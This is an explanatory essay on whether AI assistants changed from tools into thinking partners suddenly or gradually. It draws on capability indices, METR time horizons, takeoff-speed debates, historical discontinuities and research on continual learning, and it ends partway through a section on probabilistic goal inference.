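# From AI tool to AI thinking partner: sudden threshold or gradual trend?

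## What the question asks

General-purpose AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that take requests in ordinary language and respond with text, computer code or actions on a computer. At first, people used them mostly for narrow tasks, such as shortening a letter or fixing a formula. Some users now call them thinking partners. Whether that change is sudden or gradual depends partly on the evidence and partly on how one defines "partner", "ability" and "threshold".

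Suppose an analyst wants to know why a firm is losing customers. She asks an AI assistant to reformat a table of sales by region, without saying why. One assistant returns the reformatted table. Another replies that the firm is losing customers at about the same rate everywhere, so a table by region won't explain the losses. It suggests grouping customers by the age of their contracts instead. The analyst can check the reformatted table quickly. The suggestion takes longer to judge and may be wrong, but it addresses what she is trying to find out.

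### Tool and thinking partner

A *tool* here is a system that carries out what a person has already specified and whose output the person can judge at once. A *thinking partner* contributes to the thinking. It understands the person's aim, raises objections, makes proposals, and behaves in ways the person can understand. The same assistant can play both roles in one afternoon. *From Prompts to Context* (2026), a framework for joint work between people and generative AI, makes nearly the same distinction. At its tool level, the AI handles bounded sub-tasks under tight instructions, while a partner helps shape the problem-solving.

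Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, ask more of a partner. They grant that accuracy, speed and cost matter for any tool, and locate what is distinctive about a partner in its relationship to the user. From research on how people think together they derive three criteria:

- "You understand me": the system grasps the person's goals, plans, mistaken beliefs and limited time, and works differently with an expert than with a child.
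- "I understand you": the system acts and communicates in ways that people can readily follow.
- "We understand the world": the system is accurate, and works from a picture of the task that it shares with the person.

In the analyst's case, the assistant has to work out that she is investigating customer departures, she has to be able to follow why it proposes contract age, and both of them have to be right about the customers. A fluent suggestion based on a misread column fails the last requirement, even if it fits her purpose.

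Collins and colleagues judged in 2024 that existing systems met some of the criteria some of the time, and they doubted that scaling up language models would be enough to make robust partners. But they offer the criteria as aims for designers and set no threshold for meeting them, such as how well a system must understand someone. Two observers could therefore accept all three criteria and still disagree over whether a particular assistant met them last year or has yet to meet them. The criteria also leave open who leads the work and how much of it the person hands over.

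The best-known scale of AI autonomy describes those last matters. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on stages towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), sets out five ways of working with AI, plus a level zero at which people do everything themselves.

| Level | Division of the work | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | The person controls the whole task and automates dull parts of it | Revising a text with a grammar checker |
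| 2. Consultant | The AI plays a substantial part, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and settle goals and tasks as they go | Training at chess with a chess program |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads; the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Advancing science with a protein-folding system |
| 5. Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | Autonomous personal assistants (which did not yet exist) |

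A chess program may be a superb opponent and analyst but have no model of what its pupil is trying to learn. Such a program is at level 3 on this scale but fails "You understand me", one of the three criteria. The scale also continues past partnership. At level 5 the person may do hardly any of the thinking, so more autonomy does not mean a better thinking partner. Morris and colleagues do link the higher levels to understanding, suggesting that levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system can recognize when to ask for help and can model what other people have in mind.

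*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that the levels describe how people choose to deploy a system and tell us little about the system's own capacities. Morris and colleagues half concede this. In their account greater ability unlocks new ways of working without determining which one people adopt. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build their rival scale on the point: they treat autonomy as a design decision, and walk one example agent, with the same model and the same software tools throughout, through all five of their levels. (Their labels name the user's role. As the side-by-side listing in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) makes plain, "consultant" means the AI on the DeepMind scale and the human on theirs.)

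So a user can go from using AI as a tool to using it as a collaborator in a day by switching products, even if the underlying model is the same. A model can also improve for a year while its users keep using it to check grammar. Numbered levels don't imply that ability rises in steps, either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, describes the 2023 framework as treating intelligence as continuous and many-sided.

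### Four meanings of "threshold"

A claim that assistants have crossed a threshold may concern any of four things, and each has its own curve.

A *jump in level* means that one model lands well above the steady trend in ability by release date, and later models improve from there at the old rate. A *change of pace* means that ability rises faster from some date onward, though no single model has to stand out. The two are hard to tell apart when the record is short. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that recent public models could be read as one step up at an unchanged pace, but argues that this reading fails once you include the models that AI companies have kept internal.

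A *usefulness threshold* concerns how much work a person can hand over, plotted against AI ability. The curve stays low, climbs steeply across a narrow band of ability and then levels off. A *change in how people work* concerns habits, measured as the share of some job that people do in the new way and plotted by date. It usually needs better models, but it also depends on products, prices and employers' permission, and may trail ability by a year or more.

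All four can be applied to one invented history. An assistant that checks facts for a magazine gets 70% of checks right in January 2024 and gains five percentage points every six months. The editor has to redo every check herself unless at least 90% are right, so she hands over nothing until the assistant reaches that level in January 2026, and then hands over nearly everything. Her employer approves the practice for all staff that autumn, and within a month the whole office works differently. The assistant's accuracy rose in a straight line, with neither a jump in level nor a change of pace. It is also true that the editor went from no use to heavy use at a single update, and her colleagues are right to remember a sudden change in October.

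Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sees something similar in programming. He thinks coding agents, which are assistants that read, write and run code over many steps without a prompt for each one, have already transformed software work. A few programmers told him they no longer write code by hand. Yet the standard measure of ability on software tasks stayed on its earlier trend through the period. One of his explanations is that somewhat older models were already good enough, and products and habits took time to catch up. A few conversations are weak evidence for how far the change has spread, but it is coherent for working practices to change suddenly while ability improves gradually.

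### Measures of ability

The simplest measure is a model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. FrontierMath, for instance, has 300 mathematics problems that are hard for most people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that a benchmark is useful for one to three years before leading models score close to full marks, so no single test covers all the years in dispute.

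Epoch's remedy is to stitch many tests together into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The index assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m-D_b]\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise as ability rises. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50% on it. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the results at once; one edition used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. A single number works tolerably because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found.

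ECI points mean nothing by themselves, so interpreting them requires looking at scores on individual tests. In Epoch AI's table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126, and it scored 92% on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school pupils. GPT-5, at its medium setting, has an ECI of 150 and scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on the FrontierMath problems in the table.

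The *time horizon* replaces points with human working time. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and research, and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model they then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon,

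$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\log h-\log t]\big)$$

so that a task with *t* equal to *h* has a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes in that paper.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes much faster. The model gets about half of two-hour tasks right overall, but its success rate varies by the kind of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be, and professionals who know their project would often be quicker.

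Horizons also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. One of the measure's main authors says in a METR (2026) note on its limits that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *Where's my ten minute AGI* relays Tamay Besiroglu's point that AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if the researchers had chosen chess. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

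The gap is wider still for partnership. According to the METR note, none of the tasks involves an extended exchange with a human. A model can therefore double its horizon without getting any better at working out what the analyst wanted from her table. METR has since widened its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account based on MIT Technology Review, the researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth testing, or whether an argument is any good, is closer to a partner's work than finishing a well-specified program.

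### Why equal steps may not be equal

All of these measures rank models reasonably well. But to say that one model was a leap, or that progress has sped up, we need a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of ability, just as each degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* observes that a model that solves half of FrontierMath is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but we can't tell from the scores how much better, because the remaining problems may be slightly or vastly harder than the solved ones.

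The ECI's spacing comes from the logistic curve. On a test with a slope of one, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models somewhat differently. Lewis concedes that the broad picture would stay the same. He worries more that people design new tests around what current models can nearly do, so the measure changes along with the models.

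Time horizons are measured in a real unit, minutes of human work, but it isn't obvious that this is a unit of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That one update added more minutes than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5, but only about 1.3 doublings. Lewis admits that the example is somewhat unfair, because estimates at this length are very uncertain and the gap looks much smaller on the horizon for 80% success. But any exponential curve allows such comparisons, and he takes them as a reason not to equate minutes with ability. He reads the gently rising ECI chart and the steep time-horizon chart as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

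This weakens some threshold claims more than others. Whether AI progress is "exponential" or "steady" depends heavily on the axis. Claims of a sharp break are less affected, because smoothly stretching an axis can bend a straight line but cannot put a corner or a gap in it. However, joining two sets of test tasks can create a corner or gap if the newer set separates models more finely, and Lewis suspects that both the ECI and the time horizon contain such joins. Usefulness and working habits have their own units, such as hours saved or money spent, so he rates economic indicators the least bad summary. The weakness of these indicators is that a surge in spending on assistants could come from a better model, a better product built around the same model, or a subsidised price.

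## The case for a gradual trend

People who expect a gradual trend can accept every report that an update felt like a leap. They hold that weaker versions of the same ability came earlier and that the update was one small gain among many. Much of their reasoning comes from an older debate about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. The stakes in that debate are far larger, but most of the arguments also apply here.

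### Weaker versions come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the standard case for a gradual trend in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so when many people are trying, someone usually gets the worse version working first. A slightly worse version of an enormously valuable system is still worth a great deal, so the world starts changing before the better one arrives.

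Christiano also stated this view in a testable form. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It currently doubles about every 25 years. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In the analyst's case, the argument implies that assistants gradually got better at recognizing that a table by region won't explain her losses. An early one noticed only if she spelled out what she was investigating, a later one noticed a third of the time, and only after that could any assistant tell her reliably. Each was some use to her, so AI did not become her thinking partner on any particular date.

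Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a fast takeoff, disputes the second step. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognizable, even though the rate of improvement is the same. Yudkowsky's real-world example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A chimp's brain may be only slightly worse than a human's, but chimps can't do engineering at all. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimps, and again between chimps and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

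Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for their ability to do science or build technology, so large, easy improvements could go unused for millions of years. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, and would make such improvements as soon as they found them. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimps to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight when the chief executive notices, but a company that cares about profit wouldn't go years without a sales department.

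I think this reply works well for abilities that developers measure and train for, such as programming, but less well for partnership. If training neglects long exchanges with people, as METR's tasks do, then a poor grasp of what users want could hold AI back as a partner even as its other abilities improve. Companies that sell assistants have an obvious reason to fill this gap, so it probably won't last long. But general-purpose assistants are only a few years old, and a gap of even two or three years would be enough to cause a visible jump when it closed.

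*Foom and doom 1*, an essay defending a fast takeoff, argues that smooth progress needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove. If one ingredient turns out to be an easy source of ability, a gradualist can say that another will limit the pace, but can't say this about every ingredient. Computing power is the most obvious candidate for this bottleneck because new data centres take time to build, though a better training method could get much more out of existing computers.

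### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Progress can also look gradual when each skill appears suddenly. Suppose an assistant starts with none of 100 skills and gains them at random dates over four years, about two a month. If its score is the percentage of skills it has, about six of the 48 months would add nothing and about three would add five points or more. Over half a year, though, the score would rise by 12 or 13 points, give or take three or four, so a chart of it would be close to a straight line.

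The example depends on the skills arriving at scattered dates. If 20 of them need the same missing ability, such as keeping track of a long document, those 20 arrive together and the score jumps by 20 points.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on the same idea. They wanted to explain two facts about language models that seem to conflict. A model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly and predictably as models get larger. Yet some particular abilities seem to appear abruptly. Michaud and colleagues propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the share of predictions that need the *k*-th quantum follows a power law:

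$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A network that has learned the first *n* quanta still does badly on predictions that need one of the others. If every quantum improves the predictions that need it by the same amount, the remaining excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of everything the network hasn't yet learned:

$$L_n-L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

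Here $L_\infty$ is the loss of a network that has learned every quantum. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), then *n* grows in proportion to the network's size *N*. The excess loss then falls as a smooth power law, $N^{-\alpha}$, even though networks learn each quantum abruptly.

To show that the mechanism can work, the researchers trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros added up to an odd or even number. Networks failed at any one puzzle until their size or the amount of data passed a rough threshold, and then succeeded. But the average loss over all 500 puzzles fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicts.

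The evidence from real language is less clear. Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Across the six smallest models, loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so a model ten times larger has about 17% less loss. The largest model didn't fit the curve, and they left it out of the estimate. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory would suggest for a prediction that needs a single quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions draw on several quanta each. That may be right, but we would see much the same thing if skills improved gradually, so we can't tell from the Pythia results whether skills are discrete.

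The theory also gets some numbers wrong. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory can predict accurately how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. A rival "domino" model keeps the discrete skills but changes the assumption about when networks learn them. It seems to match published results better on this point, though it also fails in some cases.

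The main objection here is that a smooth average can hide the one skill that matters. In the theory itself, with α at 0.4, the value in the puzzle experiment, the hundredth quantum comes up about 1/630 as often as the first, and learning it reduces the average loss by correspondingly less. Suppose that this quantum is noticing when a column of figures doesn't match its heading. The loss curve would barely change when the model learned it, but the analyst might be able to stop rechecking every table.

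The best reply is that being a thinking partner takes many skills. Even understanding someone's aim probably draws on many smaller skills, as predicting most of the tokens seemed to. People can also make up for some missing skills, but not all of them. If an assistant can't work out what the analyst is investigating, she can tell it. But she can't warn it about a misread column that she hasn't noticed herself.

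Even a skill that appears suddenly may have developed gradually inside the network. The networks in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) slowly built up useful internal features while still performing poorly, then abruptly mastered the whole task. A researcher who could see those features might call the change gradual, although a user who sees only the answers would still experience a jump.

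### How often technologies have jumped

We can also ask how often other technologies have leapt ahead of their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most systematic attempt I know of to answer this. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures of progress related to each one, and collected historical data.

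They define a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict, and measure it in years. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. It now stands at 800, which is 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They call a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is more. They call it robust if they judge that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

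The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress in 38 trends. Only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. Ten events produced those 14, including nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers treat their figures as a loose upper bound because they deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

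A third is not a tiny fraction, even as an upper bound. Gradualists get more support from where the jumps occurred. Of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, 13 contained a discontinuity. Of six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the cotton one person could gin in a day, only two did, and neither discontinuity was large. This is roughly what we would expect from Christiano's argument, because people try harder to improve the things they actually want. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the steamship *Great Eastern* as about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. The ship lost money for years. However, six trends are a small sample.

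Two of the case studies are about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 contained no discontinuity of more than ten years. AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network from 2012, wasn't one either when compared with the previous two years of competition results. But ten years is a very high bar for AI assistants, since ChatGPT is less than four years old. A new model that was two years ahead of the trend would make a great difference to its users but wouldn't appear in AI Impacts' count. I therefore take the study as evidence against a leap of decades, but only weak evidence about jumps between one assistant and the next.

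The number of discontinuities also depends on the curve you expect, so Lewis's worry about the vertical axis applies to ships as well. Two measures of the size of Royal Navy ships show eleven and six discontinuities if you assume linear or exponential growth, but none if you assume hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster than exponential growth.

Planes improved in speed and range from 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships on the Atlantic route until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Grace explains that the transatlantic speed record jumped because planes had been getting faster for years but had only then gained enough range to make the crossing. An assistant could likewise get steadily better at analysis for years and become a thinking partner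 only when it stops misunderstanding what people want.

A gradualist can reply that anyone following the range of planes could have predicted the jump. Grace says something similar about intercontinental missiles. I agree, but usefulness still jumped, so the reply supports only the claim that ability improves gradually.

### Habits and institutions

Some gradualists care less about how fast models improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of methods, the development of applications and their adoption, each of which has its own pace. In his slides on the argument, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention and AI code editors as an example of application development. Early adoption follows, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and then adaptation,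 in which people change what they do to suit the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind ability, because institutions and regulators move slowly. A 2025 essay in their newsletter is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that meaningful integration takes time even when access is instant. This answers the objection that a new model can reach all of a product's users on the day of its release, and that nobody needs a regulator's permission to think a problem through with a chatbot. Their argument seems right for a hospital or a bank. The analyst is a harder case, because she can change her own habits in an afternoon, even if her firm takes five years to change its procedures.

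The argument is also about adoption, so it doesn't show whether ability rises smoothly. oliviahelens makes a similar objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

Slow institutions can even make change more sudden. Astral Codex Ten credits Yudkowsky with the point that regulation keeps imperfect systems off the market, so the weaker versions in Christiano's argument may exist without having much visible effect. If an employer bans assistants for three years and then approves them, its staff get three years of improvement in one day. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that thousands of employers won't all lift their bans in the same week, so total use will still rise gradually. But this is the averaging argument applied to firms instead of skills, and it has the same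 weakness, because we can learn little from the total about what happens inside any one firm.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), offers a more dramatic version of gradualism. He writes that "the takeoff has started" and that, so far, it is much less weird than it seems it should be. (The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularize the word "singularity" according to Fortune (2026), used it for accelerating progress that ends with humans and computers merging.) McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, reads the essay as describing a revolutionary technology that people adopt gradually, with AI becoming smarter than humans in many ways while most people's daily lives stay largely the same.

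Altman has an interest in reassuring people about his company's product, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* explains that Altman's forecast relies on feedback loops, in which AI speeds up research, which produces better AI and robots that build the infrastructure for more. If these loops are strong, each year should bring more change than the last. That is in tension with the gentle change Altman predicts, and it makes the calm of the first few years poor evidence about the later ones.

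A gradual trend can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous but still dangerous to ski down. Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress the post discusses, predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Someone who checked on AI only every three years could miss the whole transition, even though it was gradual from month to month.

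## The case for a real threshold

The case for a threshold builds on the fact that a smooth average can hide how the one skill that matters is changing. Its defenders can grant that assistants improve a little every month, but they hold that these improvements mostly produce a better tool, and that a partner needs something today's assistants lack or barely have.

### The missing faculty

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers, published a widely read version of this argument in June 2025. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his show. He rated the models five out of ten at this work and still hired people to do it. He argued that a model may start out better than the average person, but that his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting, while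 the models had not improved in this way.

The models lacked *continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from their own work and correction. A language model learns during training, which sets its parameters, or *weights*. After that, users can only give it instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next pupil, who has never played. Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed a model the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement was gone by the next session.

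As a rough model, suppose an assistant's value as a colleague is its skill multiplied by its capacity to learn on the job. If that capacity is near zero, even a large gain in skill adds little value. But skill still accumulates, so the same improvement in learning adds more value if it comes later. Raising the capacity to learn from 0.1 to 0.2 adds one unit of value when skill is 10, and five units when skill is 50. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes such a build-up in current models, which have vast knowledge from training and can process hundreds of pages at once, but have no way to permanently retain what they learn from those pages.

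Patel therefore expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once someone solved continual learning, partly because copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that continual learning was a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

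Yet in the same essay, Patel predicted plenty of warning. AI companies release new methods quickly, so he expected a broken early version of continual learning to come out before a good one. This is very close to Christiano's argument for a gradual trend. If the early versions are useful, they will provide some of the improvement before the good one arrives, which will make the final jump smaller.

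In the comments below the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that models differ from people here in degree. They are worse at judging whether their own work went well and need more examples to learn from, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought something other than learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks.

By December, Patel had moved closer to his critics' view. Patel (2025) writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that solving continual learning "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement". He compares it to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 already did impressively in 2020 and developers are still improving. He expects a first version within a year but thinks human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

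A second concession in that essay weakens the threshold view more than the first. He writes that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each once looked like the last big obstacle, but models acquired all three without becoming able to do most office jobs. He expects the same to happen with continual learning. If several other faculties are also near zero, improving continual learning won't produce much of a jump.

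### Learning on the job in 2026

Developers might not need to change the weights. *When Memories Get Good* argues that a long *context* (the text a model can take into account at once) and stored memories can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, perhaps an assistant could keep six months of work in its context.

Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), answers that this doesn't scale. Llama 3 70B, an open model, uses about 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in its context. Its weights come to 0.075 bits per token of training text, about 35 million times less. He thinks this compression turns a mass of observations into good intuitions. Keeping experience in context does take far more memory than keeping it in weights, but that gap may not be permanent, since Patel himself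 mentions several working ideas for compressing context.

Learning in the weights also exists in a limited form. The programming tool Cursor has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from more than 400 million requests a day. But what it learns is the same for every user, whereas a colleague has to learn how one particular firm works, and from much less data. One proposed remedy is *self-distillation*. After a long session, developers would train the model to make the same predictions without the session in its context as it makes with it. Patel imagines an assistant at the end of 2027 that works beside someone for a week, gets a thumbs up and then updates its weights with what it learned.

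The assistants people use in 2026 learn mostly by keeping notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built with more than 50 professionals, describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as following set routines to store memories and reusable skills, though they can choose what to keep within those routines. This puts them on the lowest of the benchmark's five tiers of continual learning, with signs of the second, where a system decides for itself what to learn and when.

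Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much experience helps. In one of their six domains, an assistant answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what it has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start on every question, and defined its gain as

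$$\text{gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{experienced}}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average. A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the largest gain, 25.4%. Current assistants therefore do learn from experience, as the gradualist reply requires, but they miss about three-quarters of the available improvement. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a dedicated memory system that keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive system tested. The lower gains from notes fit Patel's doubts about them. However, he is concerned with six months of work, and keeping everything in context is harder over that period than over 40 questions.

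The results in *Continual Learning Exam* are harder to interpret. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an assistant must pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. A system with a steady 75% chance of passing any level it reached would do about as well, clearing about 46% of levels and finishing about 24% of tasks. The results could therefore come from a fairly competent assistant that learns nothing between levels, or from one that learns just enough to keep up as the levels get harder. Feedback and a second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems, but correcting one piece of work doesn't show that a system will do the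 next one better.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still doubts that AI can do whole jobs as well as people if all it can do is write notes from one session to the next. He also predicts that the leading company's advantage will grow, because the best model will attract more use and so learn more. That is in tension with his claim in December that no company would get far ahead, since rivals would soon copy the first success. Both can be true only if rivals can copy a method but not the experience gathered with it. Patel now seems to expect a faster rate of improvement more than a sudden jump in ability, with partial versions of continual learning first and then models that improve faster because people use them.

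### Removed obstacles

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for a jump in value that doesn't depend on models becoming much more intelligent. He first claims that models have abilities they can't use. Until a few years earlier, they had to answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out their working. Letting them write it out was a small change, but he estimates that it helped on such problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in computing power. He calls changes of this kind "unhobbling". On a set of METR's tasks, GPT-4 scored 5% without further training, 20% as first released, and nearly 40% with better training, tools and supporting software.

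He then names the obstacles that remained in 2024:

- **Onboarding.** GPT-4 was like a clever new hire five minutes into the job, who hasn't read the company's documents or met the team.
- **Working time.** A model could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be the equivalent of months.
- **Computer use.** A model couldn't join calls, read shared documents or use ordinary applications.

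Removing all three would give firms a "drop-in remote worker" they could take on much like a new employee, and the underlying model might need to be only somewhat better than GPT-4.

The jump occurs because the assistants that come before the remote worker are useful only after a firm has rebuilt its procedures around them, which takes time. Suppose a firm needs two years to adapt to an assistant that could do 30% of its office work. After one year, with little to show for it, the firm can hire an AI remote worker that does 60% and needs no new procedures. AI ability has doubled, but the share of office work the firm gives to AI has risen from almost nothing to 60%. Aschenbrenner says only that this is plausible and that the jump in value could be "somewhat discontinuous". He also allows that unhobbling might stall and leave us with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

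Slow institutions, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a reason to expect gradual change, make this jump larger. That depends on whether the remote worker is easy to take on. Patel thinks it would be, since firms hire people all the time and an AI could read a company's whole message history in minutes. That seems plausible for the analyst's firm, but a hospital would still have to decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes.

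The obstacles have also shrunk at different speeds. The longest contexts grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to over a million by early 2024. Models can also work for much longer, at least on METR's software tasks, but computer use is far behind. Patel suggests this is because programming is easier to practise. Developers can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming problem at once, but they can't send a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout without Amazon blocking them. They have to build imitation websites instead, which is slow.

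Firms already have assistants with some of a remote worker's abilities, and the more firms learn to do with them, the less room is left for a sudden jump. A smaller jump could still come when the last obstacle is removed. For example, an assistant that can analyse a month of invoices but can't operate the accounting program needs a person to work with it. Once it can operate the program, it no longer needs that person.

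### A difference in kind

Collins and colleagues argue that more training on human text can produce a convincing imitation of a partner without the abilities that make a partner reliable. In their view, a good partner reasons with explicit models of the task, the world and the person, and developers should build these models deliberately instead of hoping they emerge from training for other purposes.

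They propose doing this with probability. In its simplest form, a system can infer someone's goal from what she does and says by

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, words})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{words}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

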